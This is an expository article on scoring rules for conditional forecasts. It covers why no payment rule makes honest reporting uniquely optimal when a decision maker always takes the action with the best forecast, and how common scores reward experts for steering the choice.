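# Why honest conditional forecasts cannot be guaranteed when the action with the best forecast is always chosen

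## Paying for forecasts about actions, before 2010

A scoring rule is a formula, announced in advance, that sets a forecaster's pay based on the probability they reported and what then happened. It is meant to give the forecaster a reason to report honestly. Statisticians, meteorologists and economists have studied scoring rules since the early 1950s. For ordinary events, like tomorrow's weather, several simple rules make honest reporting the forecaster's single best policy.

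Suppose a decision maker asks an expert how likely success is under each available action, takes the action with the best forecast, and pays the expert according to how that action turns out. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule then makes full honesty the expert's uniquely best report. The older theory of scoring rules, and the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to apply it to decisions, had given people reason to hope that such a rule existed.

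*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. The company is the decision maker, solar and wind are its two actions, and each investment would end in success (a profit) or failure (a loss). The company hires an expert. Suppose the expert believes that solar would succeed with probability 0.6 and wind with probability 0.2. The company cannot see these beliefs. It sees only the expert's report and, later, the outcome of the one investment it makes. The expert has no stake in either technology and wants only the highest expected pay.

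### Scoring one ordinary event

The older theory deals with a simpler request, a single probability for a single event. The computer scientist John McCarthy framed it in a 1956 paper as the problem of paying a weatherman. In a later letter about that paper, McCarthy (1981) described a payment that depends on the probabilities the weatherman assigned and on the actual weather. He wrote that the first task was to motivate the weatherman to give his actual subjective probabilities.

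The quadratic score does this. If the weatherman reports probability r of rain, he earns 2r − r² when it rains and 1 − r² when it stays dry. Both payments equal one minus the squared distance between the report and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the score to Brier in 1950, and many papers call it the Brier score, often with a different constant added or the scale doubled. Another classic is the logarithmic score, which pays ln r when it rains and ln(1 − r) when it stays dry. They trace it back at least to Good in 1952.

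Suppose a weatherman believes the chance of rain is 0.7. The table gives his payments under the quadratic score, and his expected score under both rules, for four possible reports.

| Report | Quadratic, rain | Quadratic, dry | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.765 |
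| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | −∞ |

The honest report of 0.7 wins in both columns of expected scores. Exaggerating to 0.9 earns a little more if it rains (0.99 in place of 0.91) but costs much more if it does not, and at a belief of 0.7 the trade is a bad one. Nothing depends on the particular number. With belief p and report r, the expected quadratic score is

p(2r − r²) + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = (1 − p + p²) − (r − p)².

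The weatherman's report r appears only in the last term, a penalty equal to the squared distance between r and his belief p. The penalty is zero only when r = p.

A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, whatever the expert believes. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery tentatively credit the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. The quadratic and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. Chen and Kash (2011) note in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* that they stay so if the decision maker multiplies them by a positive number or adds a fixed sum for each outcome. This is useful because few experts would accept the negative payments of the raw logarithmic score. These changes can't remove the −∞ in the table, so some later work on decisions leaves out the logarithmic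 score.

A rule that is proper but not strictly proper may give experts no reason to report what they believe. Chen and colleagues give the example of a rule that pays the expert $5 whatever happens. The rule is proper because no lie earns more than the truth, but every lie earns just as much, so an expert who would rather not think about the question can write down any number. The zero-one score is less extreme. It pays 1 if the outcome that the forecaster called more likely occurs and 0 if it does not. The weatherman with a belief of 0.7 then expects 0.7 from any report above 0.5, so he has a reason to report a number above 0.5 but no reason to report 0.7 exactly.

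Some attractive rules are not even proper. For example, one might pay the forecaster the probability assigned to whatever happened, so that a reported rain probability of r earns r if it rains and 1 − r if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by reporting it honestly, but 0.70 by reporting that rain is certain. Under this rule, a forecaster who thinks one outcome is more likely does best by reporting it as certain. Gneiting and Raftery criticize the rule's counterpart for continuous quantities, which is also intuitively appealing, for the same reason.

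### Why strictly proper scores come from convex curves

The truthful expected score, T(p), is what an honest expert expects to earn when the event has probability p. For the quadratic score, T(p) = 1 − p + p², which falls from 1 at p = 0 to a minimum of 0.75 at p = 0.5 and rises back to 1 at p = 1. For the logarithmic score, T(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and has a minimum of about −0.693 at p = 0.5. Under both scores, an honest expert therefore expects to earn more from events that are nearly certain to happen, or nearly certain not to, than from events that are close to a coin flip.

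The bowl shape follows from properness. For a fixed report, the expected pay at belief p is p times the payment on success plus (1 − p) times the payment on failure, which is a straight line in p. Each possible report has its own line. If the rule is proper, then at each belief p the line for the report p is at least as high as all the others, so T is the upper edge of the lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can bend upward but never downward, so T is convex. If the rule is strictly proper, each line touches the edge at a single point, so T has no straight stretches and is strictly convex.

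One can also run the argument backwards and use it to build scores. Draw a strictly convex curve T over the probabilities from 0 to 1. For a report r, take the tangent to the curve at r, and pay the expert the height of that tangent at p = 1 if the event happens and its height at p = 0 if it does not. In symbols, with T′ for the slope:

- payment on success: T(r) + (1 − r)T′(r)
- payment on failure: T(r) − rT′(r)

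For the quadratic score at r = 0.7, the curve has height 0.79 and slope 0.4. The tangent there reaches 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.91 at the right end and 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.51 at the left end, which are the two payments in the table. An expert who misreports is paid according to the wrong tangent, and the expected loss is the gap between the curve and that tangent at the expert's true belief. For the quadratic score, this gap is the squared distance (r − p)² found above.

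By the general theorem, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when its truthful expected score, T, is strictly convex and its payments come from the tangents of that curve. (At a corner, any line that touches the curve there and otherwise stays on or below it counts as a tangent. The theorem excludes rules with infinite payments, except for an infinite penalty when something happens that the expert had called impossible.) Strict convexity alone is not enough. The faulty rule that pays r or 1 − r has a truthful expected score of p² + (1 − p)², which is strictly convex, but the rule rewards exaggeration because its payments do not lie on the tangents. If a rule is already known to be proper, however, it is strictly proper exactly when T is strictly convex. The flat $5 payment and the zero-one score are proper but not strictly proper, because T is a horizontal line for the first and two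 straight pieces that meet at p = 0.5 for the second, and both curves are convex but not strictly convex.

The result took half a century to reach its present form. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), a review, credits McCarthy with the characterization for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Hendrickson and Buehler with an extension to continuous distributions in 1971. Savage used the theory that same year as a foundation for subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery then gave the general version in a 2007 journal article, and named the finite case after McCarthy and Savage. McCarthy mentions in his letter that Gleason had found an error in the 1956 paper affecting the case of just two possible kinds of weather, and that he himself never understood exactly what the issue was.

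### The assumption that the forecast changes nothing

This algebra all treats the belief p as constant while the report r varies. For example, a weatherman's report doesn't change the chance of rain. McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes his assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the decision maker. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, usually without mentioning it.

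In the problem McCarthy's letter describes, an employer hires a weatherman and chooses an action, and his earnings depend on both the action and the weather. He wants the weatherman to run the experiments he would run himself if he faced the same costs. The solution amounted to selling the weatherman the business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. But the employer's action does not affect the weather. A farmer's decision to harvest early does not change whether it rains, so the same forecast of rain applies to every choice he might make and can be tested whichever one he makes.

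The energy company, by contrast, is asking about the result of its own investment, which depends on which investment it makes. A single number for "the chance that the company's investment succeeds" would mix the expert's knowledge of energy with a guess about what the company will do. There may not even be a correct number to report. In a stylized Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, a government orders social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast can be correct.

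The way out is to ask for a conditional forecast, a probability for each outcome given that the decision maker takes a particular action. In the pandemic example the correct answers are "many infections without distancing" and "few infections with it", and both remain correct whatever the government does. The expert's report to the energy company likewise needs a row for each action:

| | Success | Failure |
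|---|---|---|
| Solar | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Wind | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) make the same point about a firm choosing among several marketing campaigns. The firm has to compare "alternative futures", and it can't do that with a sales forecast that ignores the choice of campaign.

To act on such a table, the company needs a decision rule, an announced rule that turns the report into a choice. The obvious one is the argmax rule, which papers on the subject often call the max decision rule. It selects the action with the highest reported probability of success and breaks ties in some fixed way. If the expert reports the table above, the company invests in solar. Wind becomes an untaken action, so the company never observes an outcome to compare with the forecast of 0.2.

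### Hanson's cancelled bets

Some years before decision markets had their name, Hanson proposed a way to handle the row that the company cannot check. In *Policy Markets*, a short essay dated April 1996, he asked how likely the United States was to go to war if voters re-elected President Clinton. He suggested letting people bet on war in two markets, one with bets called off if Clinton lost and the other with bets called off if he won. The two prices would estimate the probability of war under each election result, and voters could compare them.

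Calling off the bets is what turns the price into a conditional probability. Suppose a ticket costs x, pays 1 in case of war, and gives the buyer a full refund if Clinton loses. Let q be the chance that Clinton wins and c the chance of war if he does. The buyer expects to gain

q(c − x) + (1 − q) × 0 = q(c − x).

This is positive when the price is below c and negative when it is above, so traders who know c push the price toward it. The chance q changes the size of the stakes but not the buyer's break-even price. Hanson also described a version that needs no refunds. Traders exchange one asset that pays $1 if Clinton wins and there is war, and another that pays $1 if Clinton wins, with or without war. If the first sells for 6 cents and the second for 60, the implied probability of war given a Clinton victory is 6/60, or one in ten.

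By 1999 the idea had become a general scheme for giving advice. In *Decision Markets*, slides for a talk that October, Hanson (1999) proposed using speculative markets to estimate the outcomes that would follow from each decision, such as the expected level of crime given gun control. As Chen and colleagues describe the proposal, the decision maker opens one market per action and treats each as an ordinary strictly proper prediction market. After the decision, the market for the chosen action pays out as usual and the others are void. Markets add complications because each trader's pay also depends on the forecasts of earlier traders. With a single expert, the scheme is to apply an ordinary strictly proper score to the forecast for the action taken and ignore the rest of the report.

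In the energy case, the expert reports 0.6 for solar and 0.2 for wind, and the company chooses solar. Under the quadratic score, the expert earns 0.84 if solar succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, or 0.76 on average, which is T(0.6). As long as the company is going to choose solar anyway, the old theory applies in full, and reporting any other number for solar would earn less on average. The wind forecast brings no reward or penalty.

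Hanson assumes that q is constant in his calculation for the called-off bet, as McCarthy does for p. That is reasonable for a presidential election, since one trader's bet on war hardly changes who wins. But the company's choice follows directly from the expert's numbers, including the number for wind, which nobody will check. Chen and Kash observe that Hanson did not analyze how to run such a market so that participants would reveal what they know. His proposal therefore left open whether an expert still has an incentive to be honest when unchecked forecasts are cancelled but help decide which forecast gets checked.

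## The 2010 theorem: full honesty is never the uniquely best report

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, Othman and Sandholm took up the question Hanson had left open. Their result covers cancelled bets and every other formula that pays the expert based on the report and the outcome, as long as the report alone determines which action the company takes.

### The model

The model has n actions and two outcomes, success and failure. An expert holds a belief p = (p₁, …, pₙ), one probability of success for each action, and submits a report r = (r₁, …, rₙ), which may differ from p. A deterministic decision rule assigns one action to each report. The company takes that action and pays the expert f(r) if it succeeds and g(r) if it fails. The expert knows the decision rule and both payment formulas before reporting.

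Both payments may depend on the whole report. Hanson's scheme ignores the wind forecast when the company builds solar, but here the company may use that forecast however it likes. It could pay more for a low wind forecast, or fine an expert whose two forecasts are close together.

If the report r leads to action i, the expert expects to earn

V(p, r) = pᵢ f(r) + (1 − pᵢ) g(r).

The formula uses the whole report but only one number from the expert's belief, the probability pᵢ for the action the company takes. Beliefs about the other actions don't affect what a given report is worth to the expert.

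Theorem 1 of the paper states that no choice of f and g is strictly proper when there are two or more actions and the decision rule is deterministic.

### Two experts who face the same gamble

Suppose Ben, like the expert in the energy example, thinks solar would succeed with probability 0.6 and wind with probability 0.2. Ada agrees about solar but thinks wind would succeed with probability 0.5. The company will hire one of them and cannot see what its expert believes, so the same payments have to work for both.

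Under the argmax rule, an honest report from either Ada or Ben leads to solar. Whoever submits (0.6, 0.5) receives f(0.6, 0.5) if solar succeeds and g(0.6, 0.5) if it fails. Ada and Ben both give solar a 0.6 chance of success, so this report has the same expected payoff for both of them. The same is true of the report (0.6, 0.2). For honesty to be uniquely best for each expert, Ada would have to prefer (0.6, 0.5) and Ben would have to prefer (0.6, 0.2), which is impossible because they assign the same expected payoff to each report.

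In symbols, let a = (0.6, 0.5) be Ada's belief and b = (0.6, 0.2) Ben's. Strict properness requires

- for Ada, V(a, a) > V(a, b)
- for Ben, V(b, b) > V(b, a).

Only the 0.6 affects V, so V(b, b) = V(a, b) and V(b, a) = V(a, a). Ben's condition therefore becomes V(a, b) > V(a, a), the reverse of Ada's.

No choice of payments lets the company avoid this. In the table, the company tries three different payments for the report (0.6, 0.2). In all three cases, the report (0.6, 0.5) pays $10 if solar succeeds and $5 if it fails, for an average of $8.

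| Pay for (0.6, 0.2): success / failure | Average for both experts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12 / $1 | $7.60 | Ben gains by reporting Ada's belief |
| $12 / $3 | $8.40 | Ada gains by reporting Ben's belief |
| $12 / $2 | $8.00 | Neither gains by lying, and neither loses |

The last row is the best the company can do. Ben is willing to tell the truth about wind, but he is equally willing to write 0.5.

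### Such a pair of beliefs always exists

The proof used only the facts that Ada's and Ben's honest reports lead to the same action and give the same forecast for it. The theorem therefore holds for any decision rule that allows such a pair.

Under argmax, such a pair is easy to find. When one action has a strictly higher forecast than the rest, the expert can lower a losing forecast, or raise one that is already 0 while keeping it below the highest, without changing the chosen action or its forecast. An expert who gives solar 0.6 can report any number from 0 up to just below 0.6 for wind, and the company will still build solar. If ties go to solar, the only expert who cannot do this is one who gives every action probability 0, because raising any forecast other than solar's would change the choice.

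Other deterministic rules may be stranger, such as one Chen and Kash mention that picks the action whose forecast is farthest from 0.5. To cover all of them, we can treat each possible report as a point in a square, with the solar forecast on the horizontal axis and the wind forecast on the vertical axis. If the rule chooses solar for more than a negligible share of reports, those reports form a region with positive area. A region that met every vertical line in at most one point would have no area, so some vertical line meets solar's region at least twice. Two such points have the same solar forecast but different wind forecasts, and the rule chooses solar at both, which is what the proof needs. The same argument works for wind, using horizontal lines.

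The same conclusion follows from counting, without any geometry. Suppose each of the two forecasts can be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, which gives nine combinations, and that no two of them form a pair like Ada and Ben. Then for each solar forecast, at most one combination can lead to solar, so at most three lead to solar in total. By the same reasoning, at most three lead to wind. That leaves at least three combinations that lead to neither, which is impossible because a decision rule must always choose an action.

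### Why payments must ignore the unchecked forecasts

The first two rows of the table show that when the company tries to use the wind forecast, any difference in average pay between the two reports gives one of the experts a reason to lie. Theorem 4 of the 2010 paper generalizes this into a condition on payments, which Othman and Sandholm call independence of irrelevant alternatives. If two reports lead to the same action and agree about it, a proper rule must treat them alike, even if their forecasts for the untaken actions differ.

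Well-meant bonuses can break this condition. Suppose the company applies the quadratic score to the forecast for the action it takes, and adds one tenth of the gap between the two forecasts to reward clear advice. Ada's honest report earns her 0.76 on average from the score and 0.01 from the bonus. If she lowers her wind forecast from 0.5 to 0, falsely widening the gap, the company still builds solar and her average pay rises from 0.77 to 0.82.

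The argument strictly shows that average pay must be equal. The separate payments for success and failure can still differ in special cases, such as the last row of the table, where $10 or $5 and $12 or $2 both average $8 at a belief of 0.6. In a proper rule both pairs of payments must come from tangents to the truthful expected score, T, at 0.6. Their slopes are different, so T needs a corner there. If T is smooth at 0.6, as under the quadratic score, it has only one tangent and the payments must match outcome by outcome. (Payments can also differ for an outcome that the expert called impossible, which does not affect the honest expert's average.)

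Boeken and colleagues extend Theorem 4 to general outcomes and to payments that depend on the action taken. In their version, once the chosen action and its forecast are fixed, the forecasts for the other actions must have no effect on the expert's pay. The expert may still be able to gain by steering, which means misreporting to change which action is chosen. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a paper on AI agents that need approval to act, mistakenly applies this condition to the decision rule instead of the payments. A company can use the ordinary argmax rule and still give the expert a reason to lie by adding a bonus like the one above.

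The convex curves of the older theory also help explain why strictness fails. Chen and Kash show that a rule can be strictly proper only if the honest expert's expected pay is a strictly convex function of the whole table of beliefs, which means it cannot have flat stretches. But they also show that under a proper rule, this expected pay does not change with the belief about an action that isn't taken. For example, it stays constant as the belief about wind moves from 0.2 to 0.5 while solar stays at 0.6.

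### Which assumptions matter

Paying differently for different actions does not remove the impossibility. The 2010 formulas f and g do not mention the action, but Chen and Kash add it explicitly and the impossibility remains. Under a deterministic rule the report determines the action, so f and g could already depend on the action through the report. Even if successful forecasts about solar paid ten times as much as forecasts about wind, Ada's and Ben's reports would both lead to solar and be paid at the solar rate.

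Larger payments do not help either. Multiplying every payment in the table by a thousand makes the first two rows a thousand times worse and leaves the last row tied. Paying in lottery tickets drawn at random after the outcome also fails, because Ada and Ben would value those tickets identically too.

The usual version of the theorem assumes that the expert is risk neutral, caring only about average pay. Risk aversion can change which report an expert prefers, but if Ada and Ben have the same attitude to risk, it changes both their preferences in the same way. In the last row of the table, a risk-averse expert prefers $10 or $5 to $12 or $2, because the averages are equal and the payments are closer together. Both experts would then submit (0.6, 0.5), and Ben would be lying. The company could raise the other payments until a risk-averse expert was indifferent, but that would only restore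 the tie. The proof needs only the assumption that two people with the same tastes, offered the same pair of gambles, won't rank them in opposite orders, so it doesn't depend on expected utility.

A stake in the decision does not change the comparison between the two reports in the proof, because both lead to solar. If Ben owns the land on which the company would build its solar plant, and stands to receive $1,000 if it does, he receives the money either way. Such a stake can still make him want to change the company's choice, and *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules for experts who care what the decision maker does. However, Chen and colleagues point out that the decision in that model does not affect the quantity the expert forecasts. The decision maker can therefore check the forecast whatever it decides, which the energy company cannot do.

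The theorem assumes that Ben doesn't value honesty for its own sake. If he would give up even a cent to avoid writing something false, and the payments are otherwise proper, the truth becomes his uniquely best report. This protection is weak, because a two-cent bribe or the chance to save a cent's worth of effort would be enough to undo it.

The proof also relies on the expert knowing which action the company will not take. If the company sometimes chose at random, or the expert thought it might, the wind forecast would have some chance of being tested, and the company could design payments around that chance. A company that always picks the action with the best forecast can't do this if the expert knows its rule.

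### Evidence about the untaken action

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the company observes only the outcome of the action it takes. Ada and Ben disagree only about wind, and they assign the same probability to everything the company observes. To get an honest wind forecast while always taking the action with the best forecast, the company needs to base payment on some other observation that they assign different probabilities to.

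A later trial is the simplest example. Suppose the company will build solar now and test a wind turbine next year. It can score the wind forecast on that test, using the quadratic score again, and add the result to the pay for solar. If the trial has the same chance of success as the investment would have had, Ada expects 0.75 from her honest wind forecast and 0.66 from Ben's. Ben expects 0.84 from his own and 0.75 from Ada's. Each now expects to lose 0.09 by copying the other. The trial must go ahead whatever the report contains, because if the company tests wind only when the wind forecast is at least 0.3, any lower forecast again goes unscored.

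*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a study of paid advice that language models process, states the general requirement. Ordinary proper scoring works if the expert's report cannot change the probabilities of whatever the company scores it against. Della Penna's examples include the outcomes of all the actions together, and a proxy that the company fixes before it reads the report. The requirement fails when a company deterministically follows the advice and sees only the outcome of the action it took, because the report then determines which action's outcome it is scored against.

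A proxy might be next year's average wind speed, or the profits of a wind farm that another firm is building nearby. An honest forecast of a proxy reveals only the expert's beliefs that bear on that proxy. If Ada and Ben disagree about wind energy because they disagree about the weather, their honest forecasts of the wind speed will differ. But if they disagree only because Ben thinks the turbines will break down, their honest forecasts of the wind speed will be identical, and the company will learn nothing about their disagreement.

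The solar outcome itself cannot serve as the proxy, no matter how strongly it is correlated with the wind outcome, for example because both projects might fail in a recession. Ada and Ben both give solar success a probability of 0.6, so a payment based only on solar success cannot distinguish between them. The company would have to observe something more, such as whether there was a recession, and Ada and Ben would have to disagree about its probability.

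When the outcome is missing, the company can score a forecast against another informed person's forecast instead, but this needs more care. Suppose that wind starts with a 50% chance of success, and that each forecaster privately runs a test that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Ben's test comes out badly, so he now believes 0.2. The company scores him against the forecast of a colleague who has not seen his report. From Ben's point of view, there is a 32% chance that the colleague's test came out well, giving a forecast of 0.8, and a 68% chance that it came out badly, giving a forecast of 0.2. The colleague's expected forecast is therefore 0.392. If the company applies the quadratic score to the colleague's forecast, Ben does best by reporting 0.392, which is closer to the starting 50% than what he believes.

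Showing Ben's report to the colleague removes this reason for shading but gives Ben a reason to mislead the colleague. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) deal with both problems by scoring each forecaster against someone much later in a sequence. The later forecaster sees all the earlier reports and has enough independent information that any one report has little influence. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the others are paid according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, measured against the final one. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that each forecaster does best by being honest if the others are honest too. The proof assumes that all forecasters start from the same prior, are rational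 and risk neutral, and have information that is independent given the true outcome. The company also needs other informed forecasters, which it may not have if it hired a single expert because nobody else knew much about wind.

### What an expert may leave false, and what it costs

The theorem shows that no payment rule can make honesty the only optimal report for every possible belief, though honesty can still be one of several optimal reports. A flat fee achieves this trivially, as does paying nothing. Better rules have a property called quasi-strict properness, which ensures an honest forecast for the action that is taken but not for the other actions.

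A payment rule can also make honesty uniquely best for some experts while giving others a reason to misreport. Experts who give solar 0.6 and wind something lower all have honest reports that lead to solar, so they agree on the expected payment for each of those reports. If one report has a higher expected payment than all the others, it is honest for only one expert, and the rest would do better by copying it. A proper rule avoids this by giving all these reports the same expected payment.

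Some lies do lower an expert's expected payment. If the company pays by the quadratic score, Ben loses 0.01 on average by raising his solar forecast from 0.6 to 0.7, because the company will test that forecast. The only lies that never lower the expected payment, whichever proper rule is used, are those that change neither the chosen action nor the forecast for it. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam, so students spend less time on questions that are less likely to count. Honesty about untaken actions can remain only weakly optimal even when experts compete, as in the scheme for several forecasters that *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes.

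A false wind forecast can harm the company even if it doesn't build the wind farm, because the company may want the forecast for other reasons. Suppose hydropower is also available and the expert believes that solar, wind and hydro would succeed with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The expert loses nothing by reporting 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, and the company chooses solar, as it should. Then the government unexpectedly refuses the solar permit. The company turns to hydro, the runner-up in the report, and accepts a 40% chance of success when it could have had 50% with wind.

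The margin between the top two forecasts matters even if the permit comes through. If wind is really at 0.5 and solar at 0.6, another month of research might reverse the decision and could be worth paying for, but if wind is at 0.2, it probably isn't. An expert who is paid only for the solar forecast needs to know that wind is below 0.6, but has no financial reason to find out how far below, and may guess to save work. A rival that wants the company to lose interest in wind could also bribe the expert very cheaply to give it a low forecast, because the expert would lose no pay by doing so.

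Such errors can last a long time. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster wrongly predicts a traffic jam on one road, so all the drivers take another. The forecast for the road they use may be perfectly accurate, and nobody is on the first road to discover that it is clear.

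## Changing the choice: why ordinary accuracy scores reward the wrong action

The forecaster who sends every driver down the other road may have made a mistake, but Boeken and colleagues point out that a forecaster could also do this on purpose. If traffic is hard to predict on the first road and easy to predict on the second, the forecaster can expect a better score by falsely warning drivers about the first road so that they take the second.

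This is steering, which changes the company's choice and, under the best-known scoring rules, often earns the expert more than honesty does. Ben's false wind forecast, by contrast, did not change what the company built and earned him nothing extra.

### A lie that pays

The first example in Othman and Sandholm's paper has two actions, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose these are building a solar plant and building a wind plant, and that an expert called Cara knows both probabilities. The company follows the argmax rule and scores only her forecast for the plant it builds. Her score is logarithmic: 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome.

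If Cara is honest, the company builds solar. She gave 0.5 to success and 0.5 to failure, so she earns 1 + log₁₀ 0.5, or about 0.70, either way. If she reports 0.2 for solar and tells the truth about wind, the company builds wind and she expects

0.25 × (1 + log₁₀ 0.25) + 0.75 × (1 + log₁₀ 0.75) ≈ 0.756.

The table adds the quadratic score, and a third report in which Cara overstates wind instead of understating solar.

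| Report (solar, wind) | Company builds | True chance of success | Expected logarithmic score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 (honest) | Solar | 0.5 | 0.699 | 0.75 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | Wind | 0.25 | 0.756 | 0.8125 |
| 0.5, 0.51 | Wind | 0.25 | 0.695 | 0.745 |

Both lies halve the company's chance of success, but only the lie about solar benefits the forecaster. Once the company has built the wind farm, it checks only the wind forecast.

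### The preference for predictable outcomes

Cara gains because these scores pay more, on average, for outcomes that are easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues write the expected quadratic score for belief p and report r in a form that makes this visible:

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The last term is the penalty for error. The middle term, p(1 − p), is the variance of the outcome, a loss that even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0 for a certainty. A weather forecaster cannot change the variance of the weather, but Cara can lower hers by steering the company toward wind. Solar has a variance of 0.25 and wind 0.1875, so she gains 0.0625.

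Strict properness guarantees only that the expert loses by making an error in a forecast that the company checks. It does not limit what she can gain by changing which forecast the company checks. Chen, Kash and colleagues observe in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that some actions then become more valuable to the expert than others. Unlike the experts in Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Cara has no stake of her own in what the company builds, so her preference for wind comes entirely from the payment formula.

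Suppose the better action has success probability p₁ and the worse one p₂. Under the quadratic score, an expert who steers from the better to the worse gains

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − p₁ − p₂).

This is positive whenever the two probabilities add up to less than 1. Ben's probabilities are 0.6 for solar and 0.2 for wind, so he can gain by lying about solar. If he reports 0.1 for solar and 0.2 for wind, the company builds wind and his expected score rises from 0.76 to 0.84. Ada's probabilities are 0.6 for solar and 0.5 for wind, which add up to more than 1, so steering the company to wind would lower her expected score.

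The company can lose far more than the expert gains. If wind had only a 0.01 chance of success, Cara's expected score would be 0.24 higher if the company chose wind than if it chose solar, which has an even chance. An expert who believes solar has a 0.98 chance and wind 0.01 also gains by steering the company to wind. The expert's expected score rises by only about 0.01, while the company gives up a near-certain success for a near-certain failure.

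### Average pay must rise with the chance of success

The company can prevent this only if the truthful expected score, T(p), rises strictly with p (Theorem 5 of the 2010 paper). The quadratic score does not meet this condition because its T(p) falls before it rises.

To prove the theorem, suppose an expert believes the probability is p for solar and q for wind, where both are above 0 and q is smaller than p. If the expert reports honestly, the company builds solar and the expert's expected score is T(p). If the expert instead reports a probability below q for solar and tells the truth about wind, the company builds wind and the expected score is T(q). For honesty to be optimal, T(q) must not exceed T(p). Since this holds for every such pair, T can never fall as p increases.

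T cannot be level anywhere either. The company wants a strict incentive for honesty about the action it takes, which requires T to be strictly convex. If T(q) and T(p) were equal, a strictly convex T would dip between q and p, but the previous paragraph shows that T can't fall anywhere.

When T is strictly increasing, steering toward a worse action always lowers the expert's expected payment. Othman and Sandholm found scores that have both a strictly increasing T and the tangent payments of a strictly proper score.

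### Why symmetric scores fail

Most well-known scores cannot satisfy this condition because they are symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels of the outcomes doesn't change the payments. With two outcomes, someone who reports a 0.7 chance of success and sees a success earns the same as someone who reports 0.3 and sees a failure. Under the quadratic score, both earn 0.91. Gneiting and Raftery list the quadratic, logarithmic, spherical and zero-one scores as symmetric.

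Theorem 6 states that no symmetric score is quasi-strictly proper for the argmax rule. Let f(r) be the payment for success and g(r) the payment for failure, as before. Symmetry means that f(1 − r) = g(r) and g(1 − r) = f(r), so

T(1 − p) = (1 − p) f(1 − p) + p g(1 − p) = (1 − p) g(p) + p f(p) = T(p).

An honest expert therefore expects the same score from an action with a 20% chance of success as from one with an 80% chance. A curve with equal heights at 0.2 and 0.8 cannot rise all the way between them, so it fails the condition in Theorem 5.

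If a symmetric score is strictly proper, T is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises as p moves away in either direction. The expert therefore wants the company to take the action whose success probability is farthest from 0.5. Chen and Kash show that a version of the quadratic score is quasi-strictly proper for a company that deliberately chooses this way. A company that uses argmax with such a score believes it is choosing the best action, but a steering expert makes it choose the one whose success probability is farthest from 0.5.

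How much this matters depends on the decision. If every available action is more likely than not to succeed, the one whose probability is farthest from 0.5 is also the best, and the expert has no reason to steer the choice. But if every action will probably fail, the one farthest from 0.5 is the worst. Suppose a company must choose among three experimental drugs with success probabilities of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. An expert who wants the highest symmetric score will get the company to develop the third.

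Averaged over many different decisions, the expert's advice can become worthless. Suppose each action's success probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and the expert knows them all. With honest forecasts, a company that uses argmax succeeds 2/3 of the time when it has two actions and 10/11 of the time when it has ten. A steering expert instead gets the company to take the action whose probability is farthest from 0.5, which is as likely to be near 0 as near 1. The company then succeeds half the time, however many actions it has, which is the same rate as choosing at random.

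Higher pay for extreme probabilities is a feature of symmetric strictly proper scores, though *Joint Scoring Rules* attributes it to all strictly proper scores. The same paper explains why people might still want symmetry. A symmetric score spares the decision maker from writing its preferences over outcomes into the payments, which can be difficult when there are many outcomes. This is easy when the only outcomes are success and failure, because the company has already said which it wants.

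### Asymmetry is not enough

An asymmetric score can still reward steering. In *Evaluating Probabilities*, Winkler (1994) objected that under the rules then in use, a perfectly calibrated forecaster always expected the lowest score at a probability of one half. This makes it hard to compare forecasters' skill between places. Where it rains on one day in ten, someone who reports 0.1 every day expects a quadratic score of 0.91 while knowing nothing else about the weather. Winkler developed a family of asymmetric scores to measure skill better, and applied a quadratic version to rain forecasts from the U.S. National Weather Service.

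The quadratic version moves the low point of T from 0.5 to a baseline c, such as the local frequency of rain. An honest forecaster then expects

- (p − c)² / (1 − c)² when p is above the baseline
- (p − c)² / c² when p is below it.

This curve is 0 at the baseline and rises to 1 at both ends. That suits a weather service, which wants to reward a forecaster who correctly says that rain is much less likely than usual. But the curve decreases between 0 and c, so the score cannot meet the condition in Theorem 5.

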